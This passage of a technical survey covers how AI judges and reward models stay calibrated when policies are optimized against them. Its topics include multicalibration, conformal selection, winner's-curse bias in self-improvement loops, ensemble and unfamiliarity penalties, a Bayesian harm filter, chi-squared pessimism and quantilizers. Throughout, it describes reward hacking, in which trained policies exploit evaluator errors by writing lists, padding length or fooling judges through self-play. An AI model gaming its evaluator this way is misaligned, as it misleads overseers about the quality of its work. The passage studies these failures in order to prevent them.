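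Developers could ignore which outputs a policy can produce only if the evaluator were sound, meaning that it never accepts a bad output from any source. With any other evaluator, the range of outputs is especially hard to estimate when the policy reasons about its grader. Such a policy could write an exploit on its first attempt, even one that the base policy almost never produced, because the outputs it can produce depend on its information about judges as well as on its past outputs.

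## Calibrating on the outputs the optimizer selects

Ordinary calibration fails under optimization because developers check the scores on one set of outputs and rely on them for another. The natural remedy is to require calibration on the outputs the optimizer selects. Developers can try this in advance by making the judge accurate under every distribution shift they expect, or afterwards by labelling selected outputs and correcting the scores. Either way, correcting the scores changes what the optimizer selects next.

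### Multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration as a fairness condition. Suppose a lender scores every member of a poor community at the community's average chance of repaying a loan. The scores are calibrated over the community but too low for its creditworthy members. Multicalibration requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection. The groups can overlap, and any simple combination of features can define one.

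For a judge, the groups are kinds of answer. A more general version uses weightings, where a weighting c gives each output a weight of zero or more. A judge is multicalibrated for a class of weightings if, for every c in the class and every score s,

E[c · (Y − S) | S = s] = 0,

with the average taken over the base policy's outputs. A group corresponds to a weight of 1 inside it and 0 outside. Ordinary calibration is the case where every output has a weight of 1.

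An optimized policy's average overstatement is the average of w · (S − Y) over base outputs, where w is the density ratio. If w is in the class, that average is zero, so the policy's expected score equals its true quality. The same reasoning applies at each score separately, so the judge also stays calibrated on the policy's outputs.

A weaker condition called multiaccuracy is enough to get the overall average right. It requires the weighted errors to cancel only across all scores combined. *HappyMap* (2023) attributes this result to Kim and colleagues, who call it universal adaptability. A single predictor gives the right average for any new population whose density ratio is in the class, even if the predictor's designers had no data from that population.

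If w is not in the class, the average overstatement is at most the average of |w − c| over base outputs, where c is the closest weighting in the class, because errors are never larger than 1. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives a related theorem, in which the error on the new population depends on how well the class approximates the density ratio.

Suppose that 1,000 answers score 0.9, of which 400 have a polished layout and 600 are plain. All the plain answers are correct, but only 300 of the polished ones are. The judge is calibrated, since 900 of the 1,000 are correct. But if the class includes polished answers as a group, the judge has to give them 0.75 and the plain ones 1. If a policy then wrote ten times as many polished answers, its accuracy and average score would both fall to 78%.

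With the corrected scores, though, training would no longer favour polished answers, because they now score lower than plain ones. The density ratio depends on the scores, so the class has to contain the ratio that the corrected judge would produce. Best-of-N on a single prompt avoids this problem because its ratio depends only on the score, so calibration within the prompt is enough. A trained policy's ratio can depend on anything in the text, and nobody knows it before training. A class containing every possible ratio would include weightings that single out one output, so the judge's score would have to equal the exact probability of success for every output.

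### What multicalibration costs

To make a judge multicalibrated, an algorithm looks for a group and a score level where the average error exceeds a tolerance α, shifts those scores to remove the error, and repeats. Each shift lowers the mean squared error, so the process has to end. Unlike isotonic regression, the algorithm can change which of two answers scores higher.

The number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so a developer can include many groups. Small groups, however, require many more labels. In the simplest bound that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give, which they go on to improve, the number of labels grows with the sixth power of 1/γ, where γ is the smallest group's share of the population.

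Checking even one known density ratio can require many labels. To estimate the average of w · (S − Y) from base outputs with a standard error of α, a developer may need as many labels as the average of w² divided by α². For best-of-N with a large N, the average of w² can be as high as about N/2. With N = 100 and α = 0.05, the developer may need up to about 20,000 labelled base outputs, whereas 400 labelled winners would give the same precision. For a policy that training has moved far from the base policy, the average of w² can be in the millions, which makes base outputs almost useless for this estimate.

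### Guarantees for particular decisions

Decision calibration requires less of the scores, because it protects only certain decisions. In the definition of Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, a prediction S is decision-calibrated for a set of loss functions ℓ and decision rules δ if every pair satisfies

E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ(S))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ(S))],

where Ŷ is an imaginary outcome drawn with the predicted probabilities. This preserves the "no surprises" and "no regrets" guarantees of perfect calibration for those losses, although "no regrets" now compares only rules designed for loss functions in the set. For the company that skips a human check when the score exceeds 0.95, it is enough that the average score is right among answers above 0.95 and among answers below it.

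Decision calibration saves the most data when there are many possible outcomes. With C outcomes, full calibration can require an amount of data exponential in C, while decision calibration for everyone who chooses among at most K actions requires an amount polynomial in K, C and 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. In a test on a classifier of skin lesions with seven diagnoses, a simulated hospital's losses were generally much higher than the classifier's probabilities implied, and recalibration made the two nearly equal. If answers are either right or wrong, and the guarantee must hold exactly for every threshold, decision calibration is the same as ordinary calibration.

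Decision calibration covers decision rules that use only the prediction and are applied to the population the data came from. It therefore suits a filter that accepts answers above a threshold. Zhao and colleagues point out that rules using other features of the input need tools such as multicalibration.

Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, cover a much wider range of selection rules. They start from conformal prediction, a method that uses labelled examples to turn a model's output into a set of outcomes containing the true one with a stated probability. That probability is an average over all cases and can be badly wrong for selected ones. In one analysis of drug-discovery data, sets with a nominal error rate of 1% were wrong for over 30% of the compounds they identified as active. Selection-conditional coverage requires instead that

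Pr(true outcome is in the set | the case was selected) ≥ 1 − α.

The method swaps each labelled case with the selected one and reruns the selection. It keeps the labelled cases that would also have been selected and uses only their errors to decide how large the prediction set must be. Almost any selection rule works, including choosing the top K or making the best use of a budget, as long as the order of the labelled cases doesn't affect it. The labelled cases and the new one must also be exchangeable, which roughly means they come from the same source.

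When the rule picks the top K, the method keeps only the labelled cases that score above the cutoff. For best-of-N, these are the labelled outputs that would have beaten the runner-up, on average 2 in every N + 1. A 95% set needs at least 19 of them, since with fewer it has to include every possible outcome. At N = 1,000, that takes about 9,500 labelled outputs for the same prompt. Treating each prompt and its winner as a single case takes far fewer labels, because 19 labelled winners from other prompts are then enough for a 95% set. The guarantee then holds only on average over prompts, and only while the policy and the judge stay the same.

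A developer can also adjust the selection instead of the scores. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) describes a second model trained to reject inputs for which a classifier's probabilities are unreliable, so that the classifier is better calibrated on the rest. This reduced a summary measure of calibration error by 18 to 25% compared with simpler ways of rejecting inputs. But this selector was trained to improve calibration, whereas best-of-N and reinforcement learning select for high scores.

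### Why refitting can go in circles

Developers can label some of the selected outputs, refit the scores to those labels, and repeat. *Lost in the Funnel* describes how Microsoft did this for its ads. *On Calibrated Predictions for Auction Selection Mechanisms* (McMahan and Muralidharan, 2012) had already shown that the process may never settle.

In their example, the system predicts the same click rate for two ads, but users click on the first 70% of the time and on the second 10% of the time. The first advertiser bids 4 per click and the second bids 2. The system shows an ad if its bid times the predicted click rate is at least 1. When the prediction is 0.4, only the first ad appears, and the observed click rate is 0.7. When the prediction is refit to 0.7, both ads appear, and the observed rate drops to 0.4. Refitting again returns the prediction to 0.4, and the cycle repeats. Any prediction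 high enough for the system to show an ad is miscalibrated on the ads shown.

Even when a calibrated prediction exists, it may be a bad one. In another example, the only calibrated prediction that leads to any ads being shown is 0.5, and it leads to just one ad, which has no net value. A prediction of 0.54 would add a large group of valuable ads, but users click on nearly all of those, so the prediction would look far too low. Refitting would raise the prediction, bring in a group of worthless ads, and eventually return the prediction to 0.5.

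These failures occur because the bids contain information about click rates that the prediction lacks. McMahan and Muralidharan prove that if neither the bid nor the search query adds such information, a single set of predictions is both calibrated on the ads shown and best for the auction. A judge that could tell the two ads apart would score them 0.7 and 0.1, and there would be no cycle.

Fitting to all past rounds instead of only the latest one also helps. In the first example, the prediction then settles close to 0.5, the system alternates between showing one ad and both, and users click on half the ads shown. The prediction is right on average over time, although it is wrong in every round.

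*High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (Noarov, Ramalingam et al., 2023) gives a general guarantee of this kind. Its algorithm makes a sequence of predictions whose errors average out on any chosen list of events, including events that depend on the predictions themselves, such as a particular candidate getting the highest score. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the average error on an event shrinks as one over the square root of the number of rounds in which it occurs, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. This avoids the circularity, but the algorithm must receive the true outcomes after every round, and the scores can still be wrong for a while after the policy changes.

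As with Landesberg's judges, refitting the scores without changing their order barely changes which outputs win. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, found the same limitation in classifiers that answer only when they are confident. Only methods that used more information about each input improved the order much. In the example where one output in a thousand is worthless but scores 0.99, an order-preserving refit to the winners at N = 1,000 can't move the worthless outputs below those scoring 0.9. At best, it gives both the same score, 0.33, which is the winners' true average quality but doesn't help in choosing between them.

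### Reward models that change with the policy

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes R2M, a reward model that reads the policy's internal activations along with each answer. Retraining the whole reward model at every step would take too much compute, so the method trains only the final layers, a small part of the model. After every policy update, it pairs the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers in each group, labels the higher-scoring one as better, and trains those layers on the pairs. The labels therefore come from the reward model itself, not from a person or an answer key.

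The table compares R2M with simpler alternatives. Each row shows how often a judge preferred the trained policy's answers, with a correction for length in the dialogue column:

| Reward model | Dialogue (Llama 3, 8B) | Summaries (Pythia, 2.8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Trained further on preference labels beforehand | 30.5% | 67.3% |
| Scoring layer refitted at every step on its own labels | 31.0% | 66.9% |
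| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Refitting the reward model only on labels it generated itself gained 2.6 points on dialogue but lost 8.4 on summaries. Huang and colleagues attribute the small benefit to the labels, which contain no information the reward model didn't already have. That can't fully explain the loss on summaries, because extra training on real preference labels did almost as badly there.

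R2M did better on both tasks, so the policy's activations apparently contain useful information about quality. After training, R2M was also 77 to 79% accurate on a fixed set of preference pairs, compared with 72% for the original model. But neither result shows that it stayed calibrated on the policy's new answers. Part of its training objective spreads out the scores within each group, which helps the policy learn but can make the scores overconfident. If the reward model confidently overrates some kind of answer, that answer will usually count as the better one in its pair, and the update will reinforce the mistake.

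### What a self-improvement loop reports about itself

Using real labels avoids that problem, but reusing the same labels creates another. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model proposes four rewrites, tests them on a small set of labelled questions, and keeps the best one if it beats the current instructions. They also measured accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection.

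After the first round, only 4 to 39% of rewrites were real improvements, depending on the setting. In a preregistered experiment with four settings and eight runs of each, the final score exceeded true accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points with a 16-question selection set and by 1 to 5 points with 256 questions. The larger set also led to better instructions on TREC, a question-classification task, where the smaller model's true gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points. It made no clear difference on GSM8K.

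The same thing happened when the loop started from good instructions, and with GEPA, a published tool for optimizing prompts. The table shows average gains in percentage points with 16 selection questions. Banking77 is a set of customer queries to classify:

| Method and task | Reported gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| Loop from good instructions, TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| Loop from good instructions, Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
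| GEPA from a basic program, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA from a basic program, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA from its own best program, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| GEPA from its own best program, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 |

A stricter rule for accepting rewrites might seem the obvious remedy. If the measurement errors are independent and each round uses new questions, the best rule for a single round is to accept a rewrite only if its measured gain exceeds

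−μ · e²/s²,

where μ is the average true effect of a rewrite, s is the standard deviation of those effects, and e is the standard error of the measurement. Suppose rewrites lower accuracy by 3 points on average and s is 5 points. With 16 questions, e might be 8 points, and the threshold is then 7.7 points. With 256 questions, e falls to 2 points and the threshold to about 0.5.

Over whole runs, however, none of the stricter rules that Hu and Tang tried beat keeping whatever scored better. With 16 questions, a rule based on this calculation finished 2.1 points lower in true accuracy (95% interval −4.3 to 0.1). Choosing a rewrite on half the questions and confirming it on the other half finished 1.6 points lower. A standard significance test was so strict that, on TREC, it lost 7.4 points of the possible gain with one model and 12.3 with the other.

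One possible reason is that reusing the questions already makes the simple rule strict. The current instructions won partly by luck on those questions, so a new rewrite has to beat an inflated score. The experiments fit this explanation but don't test it on its own.

An independent audit worked better than a stricter rule, at least for measuring progress. The audit scored the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions, which took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the loop used with 16 questions. It removed the average overstatement and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. Detecting a gain of only a few points would take a few hundred questions.

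The overstatement in these loops came from chance, so a larger test set reduced it. A larger test set wouldn't reduce a judge's systematic errors, because a judge that overrates polished answers will do so however many questions the set contains. Finding such errors requires labels that don't come from the judge.

### How many labels it takes

If a fraction p of outputs are failures, the chance of seeing none in n random samples is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 labelled outputs with no failures.

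Selected outputs can reveal the same failure with far fewer labels. Take again the worthless output that the base policy writes once in a thousand times and the judge scores above everything else:

| N | Share of winners that are worthless | Labelled winners for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 300 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 30 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 3 |

The policy has to generate about 3,000 outputs in every case, but the judge's mistake ranks the worthless ones highest, so a person needs to read only the outputs it selects. Fewer labels are needed to discover that optimization has gone wrong as the optimization gets stronger. Labelling usually costs much more than generating, so it is worth generating many outputs in order to label only a few.

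The calculation assumes that the flaw can occur on every prompt. If it affects only one prompt in 100, at most 1% of winners can have it, and a developer needs about 300 labelled winners to be likely to find it, however large N is. If 30 labelled winners are all good, the failure rate is probably below 10%, but only for that policy, judge and value of N. A developer with 3,000 labels could use them all before training and, if no failures turned up, rule out a failure rate of 0.1% or more on base outputs. Using 300 at each of ten points during training would rule out only a rate of 1% or more each time, but would test the outputs the policy is producing at that point.

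Finding a failure also takes less work than correcting the scores. A developer may learn from three labelled winners that something is wrong, but then has to find out what the bad outputs have in common and train the judge to detect it. The advertising team used about 500,000 labels just to refit a curve.

### When the labeller makes the same mistake

All of these methods calibrate the judge to the labels, so they help only with failures the labeller can recognize. If the labeller catches a fraction d of failures and finds none in a sample of n outputs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/(n·d) instead of 3/n. By the end of Zhou's self-play experiment, the training judge rejected only 9% of wrong answers. A labeller that weak would need 11 times as many labels for the same bound, and no number of labels would give a bound if the labeller never noticed failures.

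Repeated refitting makes this worse because it removes only the failures that the labeller notices. Suppose the labeller recognizes half of the worthless outputs in the example and mistakes the other half for excellent ones. At N = 1,000, 63% of winners are worthless at first, and the labeller catches half of those. The developer then retrains the judge until it rejects every worthless output that the labeller would recognize. Now 39% of winners are worthless, and the labeller rates every worthless one as excellent.

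## Uncertainty penalties and limits on optimization

Labels can't correct an evaluator's error if the labeller makes the same error, so developers have to plan for an evaluator that stays wrong about some outputs without their knowing which. They can lower the scores of outputs on which the evaluator seems unreliable, or they can select less strongly for high scores. Both approaches limit the damage when the evaluator is wrong, but lose some quality when it is right.

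### Choosing by a lower bound

Pessimism, a principle from reinforcement learning, means ranking outputs by a lower bound on their quality instead of by a best estimate. The bound usually has the form

L = S − c·u,

where u estimates how far off the score might be and c sets the degree of caution. Suppose an ordinary answer scores 0.9 with u = 0.05, and a strange one scores 0.99 with u = 0.3. With c = 1, the bounds are 0.85 and 0.69, so the ordinary answer wins.

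If L never exceeds true quality, this rule limits the loss from choosing an output other than the best one. The chosen output's quality is at least as high as its own bound, which is at least as high as the best output's bound. The loss is therefore at most the gap between the best output's quality and that output's bound. The evaluator can be very wrong about bad outputs without raising this limit, as long as the bounds hold.

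A lower bound is deliberately miscalibrated, because true quality is higher on average. If the scores were already correct, the penalty could only do harm. For example, suppose two candidates have expected qualities of 1.3 and 1.2 and standard deviations of 0.7 and 0.4. Subtracting one standard deviation gives 0.6 and 0.8, so the rule picks the second and loses 0.1 in expected quality. A calibrated score of 0.5 already includes the doubt about whether the answer is correct. The uncertainty term u has to measure doubt about the score itself, which is much harder to estimate.

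### Reward models that disagree

One estimate of u is the disagreement within an ensemble, a group of evaluators trained for the same task. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways to combine five reward models: the mean score, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose all five models give one answer 0.8, while four give another answer 1 and the fifth gives it 0.2. The second answer has the higher mean, 0.84. But both cautious rules prefer the first answer, whether they rank by lowest score (0.8 against 0.2) or by the mean minus half the variance (0.8 against 0.79). If the fifth model also gave the second answer 1, all three rules would choose it.

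The experiment followed the design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. A reward model with 7 billion parameters defined true quality. The five proxies had 44 million parameters each in the main runs and differed only in their random seeds. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. Under best-of-N sampling, with N up to 12,500, the ensembles finished about 30% above the average single model on accurate labels and about 75% above it on noisy ones. Neither cautious rule showed any overoptimization, but the plain mean did when the labels were noisy.

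Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented the remaining overoptimization without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required a weight of 0.2, which considerably limited the policy's improvement.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion with human preference data. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two built from different language models chose different winners from 16 candidate responses more than half the time. Reward models built from the same language model tended to overrate each other's winners, so an ensemble built from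 one pretrained model, like that of Coste and colleagues, misses some of the uncertainty.

A larger reward model compared best-of-N summaries of Reddit posts with the base policy's summaries. It rated the best-of-N summaries higher 85.3% of the time when a single reward model picked them, 87.3% when an ensemble whose members shared their initial training did, and 90% when the ensemble's members didn't share it. Taking the mean of the ensemble's scores worked about as well as more cautious ways of combining them, which suggests that much of the benefit came from averaging out noise.

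Reinforcement learning still exploited errors that all the reward models in the ensemble shared. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training against the ensemble, about 50% of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was summary quality. When the reward was factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid factual errors.

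Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles usually disagree about borderline cases but can be unanimously wrong far from their training data. If each model's error is a shared bias of 0.3 plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, averaging five models cuts the noise to 0.09, and averaging 100 cuts it to 0.02. The bias stays at 0.3, and the models' disagreement doesn't reveal it because disagreement measures only the noise. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) likewise proves that as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, the trained policy converges to the one that the ensemble's biased average favours.

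The conclusions probably differ because the data differ. Randomly flipped labels produce errors that vary from model to model, whereas a habit of human raters affects every model trained on their choices. Self-play fooled Zhou's ensembles even though their members came from different developers, which is further evidence that shared errors are common.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) estimate u without an ensemble, by measuring how unfamiliar an answer is. They record the reward model's activations as it processes answers from the base policy, then train a small second network to predict those activations from the text. Its predictions should be worse for unfamiliar kinds of answer, so the squared prediction error serves as u. Training the second network requires prompts and sampled answers but no labels.

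The researchers tested this on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and OASST, the reward model that did worst in the best-of-N tests described earlier. They trained the second network only on GSM8K problems. The table shows accuracy at N = 512, with the highest accuracy at any N in brackets. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of varied reasoning tasks:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
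|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% (79.3%) | 8.5% (11.5%) | 1.7% (17.3%) |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% (81.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |
| Both | 81.1% (82.6%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline at large N, but choosing the most familiar answer, with no reward model, did nearly as well. On the other two datasets, choosing the most familiar answer did better than using the reward model with the penalty, so the reward model was making the choice worse. These results are good evidence that familiarity can be a useful signal when the evaluator is weak. They don't show how much the penalty would help a strong evaluator.

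The penalty may also detect something simpler than reward hacking. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution that ignored the required answer format first among 1,000 answers. The penalty dropped it to rank 996. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the missing format, which is easy to detect and may not accompany other errors.

The second network has to predict the activations fairly well, but it can be too accurate. Larger versions made better predictions but gave worse final results, because they also predicted the activations well for strange answers. Using a random network's activations as the target worked much worse, reaching at most 74.9% accuracy at N = 512.

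A penalty on unfamiliar answers can't catch an error that the base policy makes often. In the example where 100 of the 1,000 answers scoring 0.9 contained a polished error, those errors would be in the second network's training data, so they would get little penalty, while a correct solution by an unusual method would get a large one.

### A bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter that uses pessimism to decide which actions to block. The filter keeps a list of theories about how the world works, and each theory assigns a probability of harm to any proposed action. The filter uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each theory as data arrive.

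The filter sorts the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. It then blocks an action if the risk of harm under any of the kept theories is above a chosen limit.

If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's initial probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the filter never discards the true theory. The highest risk estimate among the remaining theories is then never below the true risk, for any action at any time. This holds even if the agent's behaviour changes the data, which breaks ordinary calibration.

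The bound assumes that the true theory is on the list with an initial probability above zero. A small initial probability makes the filter very cautious. If that probability is one in a million and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.00000005, so the filter has to consider theories that the evidence has made extremely unlikely.

A small simulation illustrates the tradeoff between safety and reward. An agent chose among ten actions, and harm occurred whenever the reward exceeded a threshold, so the most rewarding actions were also the most dangerous. With 1,024 equally likely theories, a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 0.00005. When α was near zero, the filter blocked almost every action, so the agent did little harm but earned little reward. When α was near 1, harm was frequent. At intermediate values, the filter was sometimes better and sometimes worse than one that averaged the risk over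 all theories.

Bengio and colleagues also consider faulty labels. A theory of what causes harm and a theory of what people record as harm make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate, so accurate data can't be used to tell which is right. With a small enough α, the filter is likely to keep both theories and use the higher of their two risk estimates. In principle, this lets it avoid the first action that would corrupt the records. In practice, a neural network would have to approximate all these probabilities, and the researchers list as an open problem how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in the approximation.

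### The chi-squared penalty

The second approach limits how far selection can move from the base policy. The usual KL penalty does this too weakly, because it grows only with the logarithm of the density ratio w and fails altogether when errors are heavy-tailed. The chi-squared divergence grows with the square of the ratio:

χ² = ½ · E[(w − 1)²] = ½ · (C − 1),

with the average taken over base outputs. C is the coverage coefficient, the average density ratio over the new policy's own outputs. The objective is the average score minus β·χ², where β sets the strength of the penalty.

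This penalty turns out to be a form of pessimism. The errors can inflate a policy's average score by at most √(C·ε²), where ε² is the evaluator's mean squared error on base outputs. That quantity is never more than β·C/2 + ε²/(2β), so

average quality ≥ average score − β·C/2 − ε²/(2β).

Apart from constants, the right-hand side is the chi-squared objective. Maximizing it therefore means choosing the policy with the best guaranteed quality, without estimating the uncertainty of individual outputs.

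The optimal policy multiplies each output's base probability by

w = max(S − τ, 0)/β,

where the threshold τ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multiplier grows in proportion to the score above the threshold, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. With scores between 0 and 1, it can't exceed 1 + 1/β.

Take again the judge that gives 0.99 to one worthless output in a thousand and is otherwise exactly calibrated:

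| β | Share of worthless outputs | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6% | 0.678 | 0.672 |
| 0.05 | 1.2% | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| 0.01 | 1.9% | 0.902 | 0.883 |
| 0.001 | 9.9% | 0.909 | 0.811 |
| 0.0001 | 90.1% | 0.981 | 0.089 |

With a KL penalty, quality in this example never exceeds about 0.87. The chi-squared penalty does slightly better and works over a much wider range of settings, with quality staying above 0.8 while β falls by a factor of 50. It still fails badly if β is small enough.

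*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, which explained why KL penalties fall short, also shows how to use the chi-squared penalty in training. Huang and colleagues combine the two penalties by changing one line of direct preference optimization. They prove that the resulting policy competes with any policy whose outputs the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly.

### InferenceTimePessimism step by step

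InferenceTimePessimism, the cautious alternative to best-of-N mentioned earlier, applies the chi-squared penalty without training. For one prompt, it works as follows:

1. Draw N answers from the base policy and score them.
2. Find the threshold τ at which max(S − τ, 0)/β averages 1 over the sample.
3. Draw new answers one at a time, up to N, and accept each with probability w/M, where M is the multiplier of an answer with the highest possible score.
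4. Return the first answer accepted. If there is none, return one more random answer.

Suppose N = 10, β = 0.05, four answers score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and the other six score 0.4. The threshold is then 0.6, because the two highest scores exceed it by a total of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and dividing that by 10 × 0.05 gives 1. The multiplier is 6 for an answer scoring 0.9, 4 for one scoring 0.8, and zero for any scoring 0.6 or less. It would be 8 for a perfect score of 1, so the algorithm accepts an answer scoring 0.9 with probability 6/8 and one scoring 0.8 with probability 4/8.

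If the sample is typical, the algorithm accepts about one answer in eight, and the chance that it accepts none in 50 draws is about 0.1%. Allowing more than 50 draws has little effect, because the algorithm stops at the first answer it accepts. Best-of-N instead picks the highest-scoring answer, so every additional draw is another chance for an overrated answer to be picked.

Huang and colleagues prove that once N exceeds roughly 1/β, up to logarithmic factors,

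regret ≤ constant × [√(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β],

where C now describes the policy used for comparison. N doesn't appear on the right, so for a fixed β the guarantee holds however large N becomes. True quality can still decline with N if it starts above the guaranteed level, but it can't fall below that level.

The best β is about ε/√C, or about 0.002 in the earlier example with C = 20 and ε = 0.01. With that β, the algorithm reaches the optimal order of regret. But choosing β, like choosing N for best-of-N, requires knowing C and ε, and developers rarely do. A badly chosen β makes the guarantee useless, but it can't make quality collapse as N grows, which can happen with best-of-N.

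The experiments used 8,192 samples per problem. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to the base policy, Phi-3-Mini:

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% | +3.3% | +3.4% |
| Gemma-RM | +4.1% | +5.6% | +15.4% | +18.4% |
| Llama-RM | +12.1% | +12.0% | +41.7% | +41.5% |
| ArmoRM | +13.1% | +12.4% | +21.7% | +26.7% |

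Pessimism prevented the loss with OASST but made little difference with the stronger reward models on GSM8K. The comparison also favours pessimism, because the researchers tuned its β but kept N fixed for best-of-N. Many of the differences are within the noise.

Yu and colleagues consider InferenceTimePessimism too conservative, because it penalizes any move away from the base policy, whether or not the evaluator is likely to be wrong there. One of them, Adam Block, also worked on that method. They note that it seldom beats best-of-N with a well-chosen N. The criticism is fair as to average performance, but their own method has no comparable guarantee outside a simplified linear model.

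### Quantilizers

A simpler limit works even if we know nothing about the evaluator's errors. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which ranks the base policy's outputs by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

Every output in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and the rest become impossible. For any kind of harm that can't be negative, it follows that

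expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base policy.

In the running example, the base policy writes a worthless output 0.1% of the time. With q = 0.1, the top tenth contains all of those outputs, and the rest are answers correctly scored at 0.9. A quantilizer therefore returns a worthless output 1% of the time, exactly the limit, and its average quality is 0.89. With q = 0.01, the rate rises to 10% and the average quality falls to 0.81, and with q = 0.001, every output it returns is worthless.

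Caution lowers quality when the scores are sound. In the optimizer's-curse example, where halving the raw score calibrates it, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 achieves an average true quality of 1.88. With q = 0.1, the limit on harm is ten times stricter, but the average quality falls to 1.24. Best-of-100 and best-of-10 have the same respective maximum density ratios as these quantilizers, but their average quality is slightly lower, at 1.77 and 1.09. In general, no policy with the same maximum ratio can have a higher average score than the quantilizer.

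MIRI also describes an advantage of quantilizers over satisficers, which accept any plan that is good enough. A satisficer might build an unrestricted optimizer, since that could easily meet its standard. A quantilizer would build one at most 1/q times as often as the base policy would.

The guarantee depends on a safe base policy. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) considers a human teacher who supplies both the score and the demonstrations. The teacher may forget some possible failures when writing the score, but probably won't leave out mistakes they often make. If whatever the score omits can only make an output worse, the quantilizer gives the best guaranteed value. A language model that has already learned to exploit evaluators would be a poor base policy, because its rate of harm is already high and a bound of 1/q times that rate guarantees very little.

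Taylor recognized that repeated decisions are another weakness. An agent that takes ten steps and chooses each from the top 10% can make a particular sequence of steps ten billion times as likely as it would be without this selection. Choosing once from the top 10% of complete ten-step plans keeps the factor at ten, but the agent then can't select separately at each step.

The encyclopedia entry *Quantilization* describes the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But an approximate version is easy to build for a language model by drawing 1,000 answers, scoring them and returning a random one from the top 100.

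### Can a search find the gaps in an uncertainty estimate?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, has raised a general objection to uncertainty penalties. A penalized score is still a proxy for quality, so a strong search will favour outputs whose score is too high. The penalty removes errors that the uncertainty estimate detects but leaves those the evaluator makes confidently. Eisenstein and colleagues' lists are a small example, since all the reward models overrated them.

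Suppose a penalty catches 99% of the worthless outputs in the running example. Only one output in 100,000 is then both worthless and unflagged. At N = 1,000, such an output wins about 1% of the time instead of 63%. At N = 100,000, it wins 63% of the time again. The penalty allows a hundred times as much selection at the same risk, which is valuable in practice, but a worthless output will still almost certainly win if N keeps growing.

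Yudkowsky adds that the protection can fade as a system learns. If its developers define the goal wrongly, the system may at first be uncertain what the definition implies and act cautiously. More data can remove that uncertainty without correcting the definition. Similarly, if an ensemble were trained on ever more choices by raters who favour lists, its models would all come to score lists higher, and its penalty would vanish. Making a system extremely cautious isn't an easy solution, because it may never act, and its operators will be tempted to switch off the caution in cases that look safe.

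The best reply is to limit optimization directly. A quantilizer's bound holds even for errors that nobody has imagined, and it doesn't rely on an uncertainty estimate that the search could exploit. Yudkowsky himself regards mild optimization as promising, though a search could exploit a loophole in the definition of "mild". The objection also doesn't show that every error becomes fatal. In the optimizer's-curse example, the winner's true quality keeps rising with N despite the noise.

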